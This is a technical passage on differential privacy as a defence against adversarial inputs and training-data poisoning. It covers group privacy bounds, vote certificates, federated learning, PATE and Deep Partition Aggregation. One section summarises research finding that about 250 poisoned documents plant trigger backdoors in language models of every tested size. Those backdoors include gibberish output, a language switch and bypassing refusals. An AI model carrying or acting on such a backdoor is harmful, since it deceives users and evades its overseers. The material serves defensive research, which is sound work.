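Before DP-CERT, three systems combined privacy for training records with certificates for inputs. *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019) presents one of them, Secure-SGD, which trains the weights with DP-SGD and adds separate noise to the first hidden layer during both training and prediction. Units to which the loss is more sensitive receive more of this hidden-layer noise. Secure-SGD certifies predictions using a version of the PixelDP condition. On average, it was 3.8% more accurate than plain DP-SGD on CIFAR-10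 and 10.7% more accurate on digits.

Secure-SGD's stated ε doesn't cover everything the method computes from the training images. To decide where to add noise, the method averages sensitivities over those images, and no noise protects the average. Phan and colleagues argue that this leaks nothing because the average is used only for the certificate, but it also affects training and the finished system. A developer could avoid the problem by calculating the average from public images.

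*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* introduces StoBatch, which adds noise to the inputs and the first hidden layer to protect the training data, then uses noise in the same places for the certificate. This gives privacy noise a direct role in robustness, unlike the gradient noise in DP-SGD. StoBatch makes its adversarial examples from images that already contain noise, and draws that noise only once so that the privacy loss doesn't grow with each step. As written, though, the algorithm adds the same noise vector to every image, so subtracting one noisy image from another would cancel the noise. The proof relies on the noisy images being private, so the stated ε doesn't hold if the software works the same way.

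In the StoBatch paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, StoBatch had an average certified accuracy of 42.6%, compared with 19.6% for Secure-SGD. But in a later comparison by Tang and colleagues (2022), Secure-SGD did better than StoBatch and came second to the paper's new method, TransDenoiser. TransDenoiser adds noise to inputs during private training and places a denoising network in front of a pretrained classifier.

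Wu and colleagues couldn't easily run the three older systems, so they copied Tang and colleagues' results and matched the experimental setting. Every version of DP-CERT, the simpler method, had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the older systems. At a radius of 0.7, the best version's certified accuracy was more than 250% higher than TransDenoiser's, or over 3.5 times as high, although the abstract gives the largest gain as 2.5 times. Some of the gain may come from the architecture, because DP-CERT used a small vision transformer and TransDenoiser used a much larger, older convolutional network. Relative gains also look large at this radius because few images have certificates that big.

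*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* offers a newer alternative, a combined certificate that covers noise in both training and prediction. If the attacker can change only the input, the certificate reduces to an ordinary smoothing certificate, and the noise from DP-SGD does not increase the radius. That noise contributes to the guarantee only when the attacker can also change training records.

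## Does training noise guard against poisoned training data?

DP-SGD gives some protection against data poisoning, because poisoning changes training records and differential privacy limits the effect of such changes. The guarantee is defined for a single record and weakens exponentially as the attacker controls more records. At the values of ε that developers commonly accept, it guarantees very little protection against an attacker who controls more than a handful.

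### From one changed record to several

Group privacy is the guarantee that differential privacy gives when k records change at once. To derive it, change the records one at a time. This gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ, each a neighbour of the next, and the definition of differential privacy applies to every link. For two changes,

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ.

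The factors of e^ε multiply, and they also inflate the later δ terms. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, give the general form:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two parts grow as follows.

| Records changed | Factor e^(kε) | Added probability |
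|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 442,413 | 2.6 |

At 13 records, the added probability alone exceeds 1, so the inequality would hold for any training algorithm. If ε refers to adding or removing a record, an attacker's edit to an existing record counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers at most six edits.

### What an attacker can gain

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses group privacy to derive a limit on what poisoning can achieve. The attacker picks a cost function that is lower for models closer to what the attacker wants. It could be the squared distance between the model's weights and some target weights, for example. Private training is random, so the attacker can only try to lower the expected cost J.

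If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, an attacker who changes k records can't lower the expected cost below

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data).

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a non-negative cost is the area under the curve of Pr[cost > a], from a = 0 upwards. "The cost exceeds a" is one of the outcomes S in the definition of differential privacy, so changing one record can reduce its probability by at most a factor of e^ε. This holds at every point on the curve, so it also holds for the expected cost. Each further record changed contributes another factor of e^ε.

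To divide the expected cost by τ, an attacker must therefore change at least (1/ε) ln τ records.

| Reduction in cost | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 times | 47 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 70 | 7 | 1 |

These numbers are minimums. At ε = 1, the theorem shows that two records are too few, but not that three are enough. At ε = 8, it guarantees almost no protection, since it would allow a single record to divide the cost by nearly 3,000.

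A nonzero δ weakens the result further, because the theorem no longer rules out an attacker reducing a positive expected cost to zero, as it does when δ = 0. Suppose the cost ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 on clean data. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the lower limit on the expected cost reaches zero at 12 poisoned records.

The limit is also relative to how well the attacker would do if the training data were clean. If privacy noise already makes the model misclassify the attacker's target half the time, the theorem only limits how much poisoning can raise that rate.

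### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to test how well private learners resist poisoning in practice. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise drawn. The attack first chooses which records to change, then adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the expected value of the attacker's loss function. To choose the records, the best version first solved an easier problem in which it could alter every record at a small penalty, then kept the k records that had changed the most.

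The attacks targeted logistic and ridge regression, made private by adding noise either to the loss function or to the trained weights. One experiment used 317 two-dimensional training points and an ε of 0.1. The table shows the expected cost for three goals. The first goal's cost is negative because it is minus the loss the attacker wants to raise.

| Attacker's goal | 10 points changed | All 317 changed |
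|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on chosen test points | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Make the model predict chosen labels | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Move the weights to a target | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Controlling ten points made little difference. For the second goal, even controlling every point lowered the cost by only about a third compared with controlling ten, although the theorem allows a reduction by a factor of more than 10¹³.

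Larger attacks succeeded on real data. In one dataset, which described the spines of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Changing up to 100 records brought the expected loss on the false labels below 0.69, the value for a coin flip, even with ε = 0.1. Another attack, with ε = 1, raised the predicted quality of one of the worst red wines by changing 100 of 1,598 records.

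Private learners were harder to poison than the theorem guarantees. Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The theorem is based only on the privacy guarantee, not on how the learner works, and a better attack might do more damage. The first reason must account for part of the gap, because the theorem's limit soon becomes so low that no real learner would reach it. With 100 changed records and ε = 0.1, a non-negative cost could in theory fall to 0.005% of its clean value, but the noise in the model's weights would usually keep it well above that.

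### Certifying a vote over trained models

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) gives a much tighter guarantee for DP-SGD by treating training like randomized smoothing. Instead of taking a vote over noisy copies of an image, as smoothing does, it takes a vote over models trained on the same data with different random batches and noise. The certificate for a test image is the number of training records an attacker could add or remove without changing the winning label.

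1. Train many models with DP-SGD and have each one classify the image.
2. From the votes, compute a lower bound p₁ on the probability that a newly trained model gives the winning label, and an upper bound p₂ for the runner-up.
3. Choose a number of changed records, R. Compute the privacy profile for R changes, which is the smallest valid δ for each ε. Accounting software combines the profiles of the training steps.
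4. Check whether max e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1, choosing the best ε for each term.
5. Repeat with larger R until the check fails.

The first term in step 4 is the lowest probability the winner could fall to. The second is 1 minus the highest probability the runner-up could rise to. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the winner stays ahead.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of 128. For CIFAR-10, that means each of the 50,000 images enters a given batch with probability 0.00256. The paper finds that with these settings, a training step hides one record about as well as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/0.00256, or 1,172 times the largest contribution the record can make. Eight epochs take 3,125 steps, so one record has a total privacy loss of

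μ ≈ √3,125/1,172 = 0.048,

and k records have a loss of at most about 0.048k. As in smoothing, the winner keeps its majority while this is below Φ⁻¹(p₁). With two labels, this approximation gives the following certificates.

| Models that give the winning label | Records the attacker can change |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5 |
| 90% | 26 |
| 99% | 48 |
| 99.9% | 64 |

A μ of 0.048 corresponds to an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The group privacy formula, applied to that single (ε, δ) pair, would cover about 25 records when 99% of models agree, roughly half as many as the full profile. These certificates are possible because training is far more private than usual. At ε = 3, the guarantee would cover only a few changed records even if all the models agreed.

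The profile method gave higher certified accuracy under poisoning than earlier accounting for DP-SGD. Certified accuracy fell when the models trained for more epochs, as expected if the privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of steps. By the approximation above, training for 15 epochs instead of 8 would reduce the certificate at 99% agreement from 48 records to 35.

### An error in earlier certificates

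The same paper corrects a mistake in a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues, which assumed that r changed records together could move the sum of clipped gradients by at most one clipping norm. Each record can move the sum by that much, so r records can move it by up to r clipping norms. With ten changed records and a noise multiplier of 3, the noise is 0.3 times the size of the largest possible change, not 3 times. The old formula therefore overstated how many changed records the guarantee covers.

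A simple correction treats any batch that contains at least one changed record as if it contained all r of them. This is valid but pessimistic, because with r = 10 and the CIFAR-10 settings, about 2.5% of batches would contain a changed record, and 99% of those would contain exactly one. The profile method instead uses the true probability of each possible number of changed records in a batch.

The method also considers additions and removals separately. If an attacker can make 100 changes, they might add 100 records, remove 100, or mix the two. The method checks all 101 combinations and uses the worst one. This takes more work, but merging the combinations into a single profile first would give a weaker certificate.

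### The cost of training many models

The number of trained models limits the certificate because their votes are only a sample, even when unanimous. Suppose a developer accepts a 0.1% chance that the estimate of p₁ is too high. If 100 models all agree, the lower bound on p₁ is 93%, which certifies about 31 records at the CIFAR-10 settings. If 1,000 agree, the bound is 99.3%, which certifies about 51. The developer can train the models in parallel and reuse them for every test image, but training 1,000 large language models would be infeasible.

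Publishing all the voting models also weakens privacy. Each is trained with independent noise but on the same data, so the privacy loss from 1,000 models is √1,000 times that of one, or about 1.5 instead of 0.048. This doesn't weaken the poisoning certificate, which concerns the probability that one newly trained model gives a particular label.

A developer who deploys a single model still gets some protection, though it is weaker than a vote's. If a model trained on clean data has a 99% chance of giving a particular label, changing ten records can't lower that chance below about 97%. The certificate for a vote adds certainty only about the winning label, and any one model may still give a different answer.

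### Poisoned data and an altered input together

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test image. To cover this case, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* adds Gaussian noise to the test image as well and combines the profiles of the two kinds of noise. The squares of the privacy losses add up, so in the bell-curve approximation the winner keeps its majority if

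(0.048k)² + (‖v‖/s)² < (Φ⁻¹(p₁))²,

where v is the change to the image and s is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. The attacker can spend a fixed total on the two kinds of change. If 99% of the noisy votes agree, an attacker who leaves the image alone can change 48 records. If the change to the image is as long as s, the certificate covers 44 records, and at twice that length it covers 24.

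The joint certificate is useful against faint triggers, but visible ones tend to be too large for it. Painting a 3 × 3 white square on the black background of a handwritten digit changes nine pixels from 0 to 1, a change with a Euclidean length of 3. With s = 0.2, that is 15 times s, so no certificate would be possible even if the training data were clean.

The paper also considers attackers who can only slightly alter some training images, rather than replace them. Against such attackers, adding fresh noise to the training images strengthens the certificate. If an attacker moves one image by one standard deviation of this noise, the distributions of noisy images before and after the change overlap by about 62%. The attack therefore affects at most 38% of draws, and δ shrinks to at most 38% of its previous value at every ε. Input noise doesn't provide this benefit when the attacker can replace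 an image entirely, because the two distributions may then barely overlap.

### Malicious users in federated learning

In federated learning, many users train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Each selected user trains a copy of the model locally and sends back the change in its weights. A malicious user can send any change, which makes poisoning easier than in ordinary training.

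In the private version that Xie and colleagues study, the server clips users' updates and adds noise, as DP-SGD does with records' gradients. Because the server does the clipping, a malicious user can't skip it. Group privacy therefore applies to k malicious users regardless of what they send.

Xie and colleagues use two kinds of certificate. The first is a lower limit on the attacker's expected cost, which extends Ma and colleagues' result to federated learning. The second guarantees that a test input keeps its label. They tested both on two image datasets and on tweets, against backdoors, flipped labels and several attacks that manipulate the updates directly.

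Stronger privacy always improved the limit on the attacker's cost, and the limit was close to the measured cost when there were few attackers or the attack was strong. But stronger privacy helped the certificate for labels only up to a point, after which it did harm. The reason is that the label certificate also needs a clear winner. With δ = 0, k malicious users can divide the winner's probability by e^(kε) and multiply the runner-up's by the same factor, so the winner is safe if

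k < ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ε),

where p_A and p_B are the two probabilities. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how extra noise can first help and then hurt.

| ε | Winner | Runner-up | Malicious users tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 0 |

A model that has learned almost nothing is hard for an attacker to steer, but its predictions are also too uncertain to certify. Similarly, Xie and colleagues could certify against fewer attackers when users' data differed more, because the shared model was less accurate. Certificates also varied between training algorithms with the same ε, for example when one clipped each layer separately and another clipped the whole update.

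### Clipping and noise as a practical defence

Clipping and noise can weaken backdoors even when the formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. Xie and colleagues review experiments in which DP-SGD reduced the effect of poisoning in ordinary training, and others in which clipping users' updates and adding noise reduced backdoors in federated learning. A likely reason is that a poisoned record conflicts with what the model has learned from clean data, so it tends to have a large gradient, and clipping removes most of its extra influence.

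An attacker who expects clipping can adapt to it, as Jagielski and colleagues did when they redesigned the backdoor records in their audits. Xie and colleagues note that newer attacks have defeated many federated defences that researchers had tested only against specific older attacks. Stopping a standard backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows about it.

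### Certificates without noise

A model can be certified against poisoning without training noise. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues calculate a range for each weight that contains every value the weight could take after any allowed poisoning of the training data. If the model gives a test input the same label for all weights within these ranges, no such poisoning can change that label.

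As Ghitu and Wicker describe it, the method follows the training run step by step and clips every entry of each record's gradient to a fixed limit. In each batch, it treats k records as having gradients at that limit in the most damaging direction, and calculates the possible gradients of the other records from the current weight ranges. The updated ranges are then used in the next step.

For example, suppose each gradient entry lies between −1 and 1, the batch size is 100 and the learning rate is 0.1. Replacing one record can change an entry of the average gradient by up to 2/100, which changes the corresponding weight by up to 0.002 in one step. If these changes were all in the same direction, the weight could move by 2 over 1,000 steps. With batches of 1,000, it could move by only 0.2. The real ranges must also allow for changes in the other records' gradients, which can widen them.

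This worst case grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the privacy loss in DP-SGD grows only with the square root of that number, because fresh noise partly hides each shift. However, abstract gradient training certifies a single trained model with certainty and without a vote. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) also avoids noise, but it has to train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote among them. Ghitu and Wicker estimate that abstract gradient training takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary run for each value of k.

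Sosnin and colleagues cover both attackers who can make limited changes to records and attackers who can insert anything. They assume the attacker knows the data, the model and its starting weights. A certified prediction is always safe, but the method may fail to certify some safe predictions. This is mainly a problem for deep networks, because the ranges become looser as they pass through more layers.

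### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models are especially exposed to poisoning because much of their training text comes from public websites that an attacker could edit. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

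The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks produced increases above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, whose extra clean data gave it no apparent protection.

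Other backdoors followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. The number also mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

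The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps for the attack to work. If so, DP-SGD's random batches wouldn't offer much protection, because they spread a small number of poisoned examples over many steps.

Group privacy also depends on the number of records changed, not their share of the data, so it is the right kind of guarantee for this threat. But the guarantee is far too weak to be useful against 250 poisoned records. At ε = 1 and k = 250, the factor e^(kε) is about 4 × 10¹⁰⁸. Limiting the increase in the probability of a backdoor to a factor of 10 would require ε below 0.0092, even with δ = 0.

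Google's VaultGemma has a privacy guarantee with an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The group privacy formula extends this guarantee to several sequences at once, but with VaultGemma's ε and δ, it gives no guarantee for 13 or more. The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill about 410 sequences.

In principle, a private training run could limit the effect of the whole attack. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens (about 254 million sequences), one pass in batches of 1,000 with a noise multiplier of 1 gives μ ≈ 0.0026 per sequence. If a behaviour had a 1% chance of appearing after training on clean data, 410 poisoned sequences could raise that chance to at most about 10%. But the length of the noise in each averaged gradient would be 114 times the clipping norm, compared with 0.04 times for VaultGemma, so the model would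 almost certainly learn nothing useful.

Even without a guarantee, a private model might resist the attack, which Souly and colleagues tested only with ordinary training. One reason for concern is that DP-SGD lets a model learn patterns that recur in many records, such as a trigger that appears in 250 documents. Diwan and colleagues found that it did so with repeated text.

### When robustness gives privacy

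Robustness can also make it easier to protect privacy. An estimator is a rule that computes a quantity, such as an average, from a dataset. If changing a few records can't move an estimator's result very far, a small amount of noise can hide any one record's influence. Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei developed this idea in 2009 for robust statistics such as the median. Jin and colleagues point out that this work makes the estimator private, rather than each prediction of a finished model. A model's resistance to adversarial examples isn't enough, because the approach requires robustness to changed records.

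Suppose a dataset has 101 salaries, one at each multiple of £1,000 from zero to £100,000. The median is £50,000. To move it to £53,000, someone would have to replace three of the lower salaries with high ones. For each possible answer y, let s(y) be the smallest number of records one would have to replace to make y the median. A private algorithm can then choose its answer at random, with probability proportional to

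exp(−ε · s(y)/2).

Replacing one record changes every s(y) by at most 1. That changes each answer's weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, the algorithm returns a value within £10,000 of the true median 99.5% of the time.

The same method is inaccurate for the mean if salaries have no upper limit. Replacing one record can then move the mean to almost any value, so nearly every answer has the same weight and the result is close to a random guess. The method is always private but accurate only for a robust estimator.

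Two 2023 papers, one by Asi and colleagues and one by Hopkins and colleagues, showed that this conversion works for robust estimators in general. The conversion gets harder as the number of quantities being estimated grows, because the random choice is then made among exponentially more possible answers. To stay accurate with d quantities, the estimator has to withstand changes to roughly d/ε records, which is about a million records for a network with a million weights and ε = 1. Computing s(y) is also infeasible for many problems, although Hopkins and colleagues found efficient methods for some, including estimating the mean of data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions.

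Ghitu and Wicker apply a related idea to trained models, using the weight ranges from abstract gradient training.

1. Calculate the ranges for several numbers of changed records, k.
2. Use them to bound A(k), the furthest that one more change could move the weights after k records have already changed.
3. Find the largest value of e^(−βk) · A(k) over all k, where β is a small positive number.
4. Add noise to the finished weights in proportion to that value.

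The third step is necessary because the amount of noise depends on the data and could itself reveal something about them. Changing one record changes the dataset's distance from any other dataset by at most one, so the discount e^(−βk) limits the change in the noise level to a factor of e^β.

For a guarantee with δ = 0, β can be at most ε divided by six times the number of weights. A model with many weights therefore gets almost no discount, and the noise has to cover attacks that change a large part of the dataset, so Ghitu and Wicker certified small models. One had 45 weights and recognized five digits, and another classified film reviews using features from a pretrained network. With δ = 10⁻⁵, both were about as accurate at ε = 1 as models trained without privacy. With δ = 0, reaching that accuracy required an ε of 15 for digits and 5 for reviews.

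## What does noise on a vote over labels protect?

PATE adds noise to vote counts, not to gradients, weights or inputs. The noise hides how any one training record affected a label. A large voting margin also makes a label hard to change by poisoning, but that protection doesn't come from the noise. Neither the noise nor the margin guarantees robustness to altered inputs.

### From private records to a public student

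Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the method, which works as follows.

1. Split the private records into parts that don't overlap.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each part. Any learning method will do, and this step needs no noise.
3. Give every teacher the same unlabelled public input and count the votes nⱼ for each label j.
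4. Add fresh noise to every count and release only the label with the highest noisy count.
5. Do this for a limited number of public inputs, then train a student model on those inputs and labels. Publish the student and keep the teachers secret.

Each record belongs to one part of the data, so it can affect only one teacher. Changing the record can move at most one vote from one label to another, even if that teacher has memorized it. This limits each record's influence, as clipping does in DP-SGD. Training the student is post-processing of the noisy labels, so people can query the student any number of times without further privacy loss.

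Splitting the data makes each teacher worse. With 250 teachers, each one trained on about 240 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST and was right 83.9% of the time on average. The noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time, and the student reached 98.0%. The student could do better than the vote because it had about 9,000 public images to learn from, although only 100 of them had labels. Unlike DP-SGD, PATE therefore needs public inputs that resemble the private ones.

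### Why agreement costs less privacy

Suppose 250 teachers cast 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for "fox", and the noise on each count is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 40. The difference between two independent noise values has standard deviation 40√2, or 56.6. "Dog" therefore overtakes "cat" with probability

Φ(−(150 − 60)/56.6) = Φ(−1.59) ≈ 0.056.

For "fox" the probability is 2.6%. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) bounds the winner's chance of losing by the sum of these probabilities, which is 8.2% here.

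The next table shows what happens if one changed record moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up.

| Votes | Runner-up overtakes winner | After one vote moves |
|---|---|---|
| 240, 6, 4 | 0.0018% | 0.0021% |
| 150, 60, 40 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 110, 108, 32 | 48.6% | 50.0% |

When nearly all the teachers agree, an observer sees the same label almost every time, with or without the changed record, so the label reveals very little about that record. In a close vote, the same record changes the probability of a label by 1.4 percentage points. Close votes tend to occur on inputs that are ambiguous or that the teachers haven't learned to classify, so the labels that reveal the most about a record are also the most likely to be wrong.

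Noise is less likely to overturn a majority vote when there are more teachers. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, show that with two labels and k teachers in full agreement, noise flips the result with probability 1 − Φ(k/(σ√2)). At σ = 40, that is 3.9% for 100 teachers and about 0.0005% for 250. Beyond some number, though, each teacher has too little data to be accurate. Flips are also more common for inputs near a decision boundary, because teachers disagree most about them.

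### Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and refusing to answer

The 2016 version used Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails. With a scale of 20, each label has a privacy loss of at most ε = 0.1. Worst-case accounting gives a total of ε = 5.80 for 100 labels on digits and about 26 for 1,000 labels on photographs of house numbers. Papernot and colleagues reduced these totals to 2.04 and 8.19 by counting less privacy loss for votes with strong agreement.

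The 2018 version switched to Gaussian noise because its tails are thinner. If the winner leads by six times the noise scale, the two papers' formulas put a rival's chance of overtaking at up to 0.5% with Laplace noise and 0.001% with Gaussian noise. This matters most when there are many labels, since each one is another chance for a large noise value to produce a false winner. (At a lead of four times the scale, the 2018 paper's text gives a chance of about 10⁻⁷ for Gaussian noise, but its own formula gives 0.2%.)

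The 2018 version can also withhold a label. The Confident variant adds noise to the winner's count and releases a label only if the result exceeds a threshold. This check needs heavy noise because it uses up some privacy on every input, whether or not a label is released. At the settings for digits, with a threshold of 200 votes and noise of 150, a unanimous vote of 250 teachers would pass 63% of the time and the "cat" vote 37% of the time. The check favours clear votes but doesn't reliably remove unclear ones. The Interactive variant also skips inputs on which the student already agrees with the teachers.

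| Data | Version | Labels | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Digits | Confident | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | Confident | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
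| Glyph | Interactive | 4,341 | 0.84 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

Glyph is a dataset of computer-font characters with 150 classes, and at least 10% of its images are mislabeled. Papernot and colleagues had about 65 million images for training teachers, enough to train 5,000 teachers on 13,000 images each. Few organizations have that much private data for a single task.

The ε values in the table aren't directly comparable with those for DP-SGD. They depend on how strongly the teachers agreed, and therefore on the private data, so publishing an exact value could itself leak information about that data. The 2018 paper shows how to release a noisy version for less than 50% extra privacy loss. Standard worst-case accounting would give an ε of 8.42 instead of 2.03 for the Confident student on Glyph, and 10.14 instead of 0.84 for the Interactive one. *Generalized PTR* (2023) describes it as an open problem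 to prove that the published student is private under the data-dependent analysis. Its solution is to fix a privacy budget in advance and test privately whether the run stayed within it.

Strict privacy budgets work much better on easy tasks. In *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022), ordinary PATE with ε = 1 produced about 365 labels for digits, 97% of them correct, and about 90 for house numbers, 65% of them correct. Giving weaker protection to people who accept it raised the number of house-number labels to about 400 but hardly changed their accuracy. *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022) notes that the extra noise on the votes needed for stronger privacy puts more wrong labels into the student's training set.

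### Poisoned records move few votes

An attacker who poisons one record can corrupt at most one teacher. In the example, "cat" leads "dog" by 90 votes, and each vote that moves from "cat" to "dog" reduces the lead by two. After 44 moves, "cat" still wins by 106 to 104, and the 45th makes a tie.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this count into a certificate. Their method, DPA, takes the same kind of vote as PATE but adds no noise. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the label is safe against

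⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

inserted or deleted records, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. For 150 and 60 votes, with ties going to the runner-up, that is 44.

The certificate requires the models trained on unchanged parts to stay exactly the same. DPA therefore assigns each record to a part using only that record's contents, so inserting one record can't move the others to different parts. It also sorts the records and fixes the random seeds. Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may be assigned to a different part. The 44 changes therefore cover only 22 altered records.

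The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still both correctly labelled and certified.

| Data | Parts | One model's accuracy | Vote's accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
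| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so large certificates need many parts. Twenty images per model were enough for a useful vote on digits, but 200 weren't enough on CIFAR-10, where the larger number of parts gave a smaller certificate.

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn general features from all the training images and use only the labels from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this raised the vote's accuracy to 89.0%, and half the test images were certified to keep their correct label even if an attacker changed 392 training labels. The limit on votes is still a serious obstacle for language models. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, and certifying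 a language model against that many would take at least 500 separately trained models.

Adding PATE's noise to the vote removes the certainty that DPA provides.

| Votes moved from "cat" to "dog" | Leader without noise | Chance that "dog" beats "cat" with noise of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cat | 5.6% |
| 10 | Cat | 10.8% |
| 20 | Cat | 18.8% |
| 44 | Cat | 48.6% |
| 60 | Dog | 70.2% |

When the vote is noisy, poisoning gradually changes the odds of each label, and no label is certain even on clean data. Without noise, as in DPA, the vote isn't private, because a single record can decide a near tie.

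A certificate for each label could also protect a student model. Suppose a student trains on 286 labels from a vote without noise, and the smallest certificate among those labels is 10. Inserting or deleting up to ten records would then leave all 286 labels unchanged. If the student's training is also repeatable, it would produce the same model. With noisy votes, the student has only the weaker guarantee from group privacy. Neither guarantee covers public inputs that an attacker has planted in the student's training data.

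### Partition and vote as a random mechanism

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* includes a theorem that fits DPA into the same framework as DP-SGD and randomized smoothing. DPA has no randomness, so the analysis introduces some, which can be pictured as drawing one of the N models at random and reporting its label. If R changes to the training data affect at most R models, the drawn model is unaffected with probability at least 1 − R/N. The privacy profile is therefore δ = R/N for every ε ≥ 0.

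With p₁ and p₂ as the winner's and runner-up's shares of the vote, the general condition for a certificate reduces to

p₁ − p₂ > 2R/N.

In the example, p₁ − p₂ = 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 and N = 250, so R must be below 45, which again gives 44. The theorem counts a substituted record as a single change, but under Levine and Feizi's way of assigning records, that is valid only if the new record goes into the same part as the one it replaces.

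This profile is useful for robustness but far too weak as a privacy guarantee. In a dataset of n = 60,000 records, δ for one record would be 1/250. That is about 240 times 1/n, and δ should be well below 1/n.

The benefit of the theorem is that the profile can be combined with others. If the classifier also adds noise to the test input, and that noise has profile δ_b(ε), the whole system has the profile

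δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

All the protection against a changed image comes from the noise on the input. Suppose the vote shares stay at 60% and 24% when the models classify copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. If the training data is clean, an attacker cannot change the winner by shifting the image less than 0.48s. That limit falls to 0.29s if the attacker also makes 20 changes to the training data, and to about 0.01s with 44 changes.

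### Changed inputs can move every vote at once

Noise on the vote counts makes the result change smoothly as votes move. With σ = 40, moving one vote changes the probability that one label beats another by at most about 1.4 percentage points. The training records are divided among the teachers, so changing one record can move at most one vote. But all the teachers see the same input, and nothing limits how many votes a small change to it can move.

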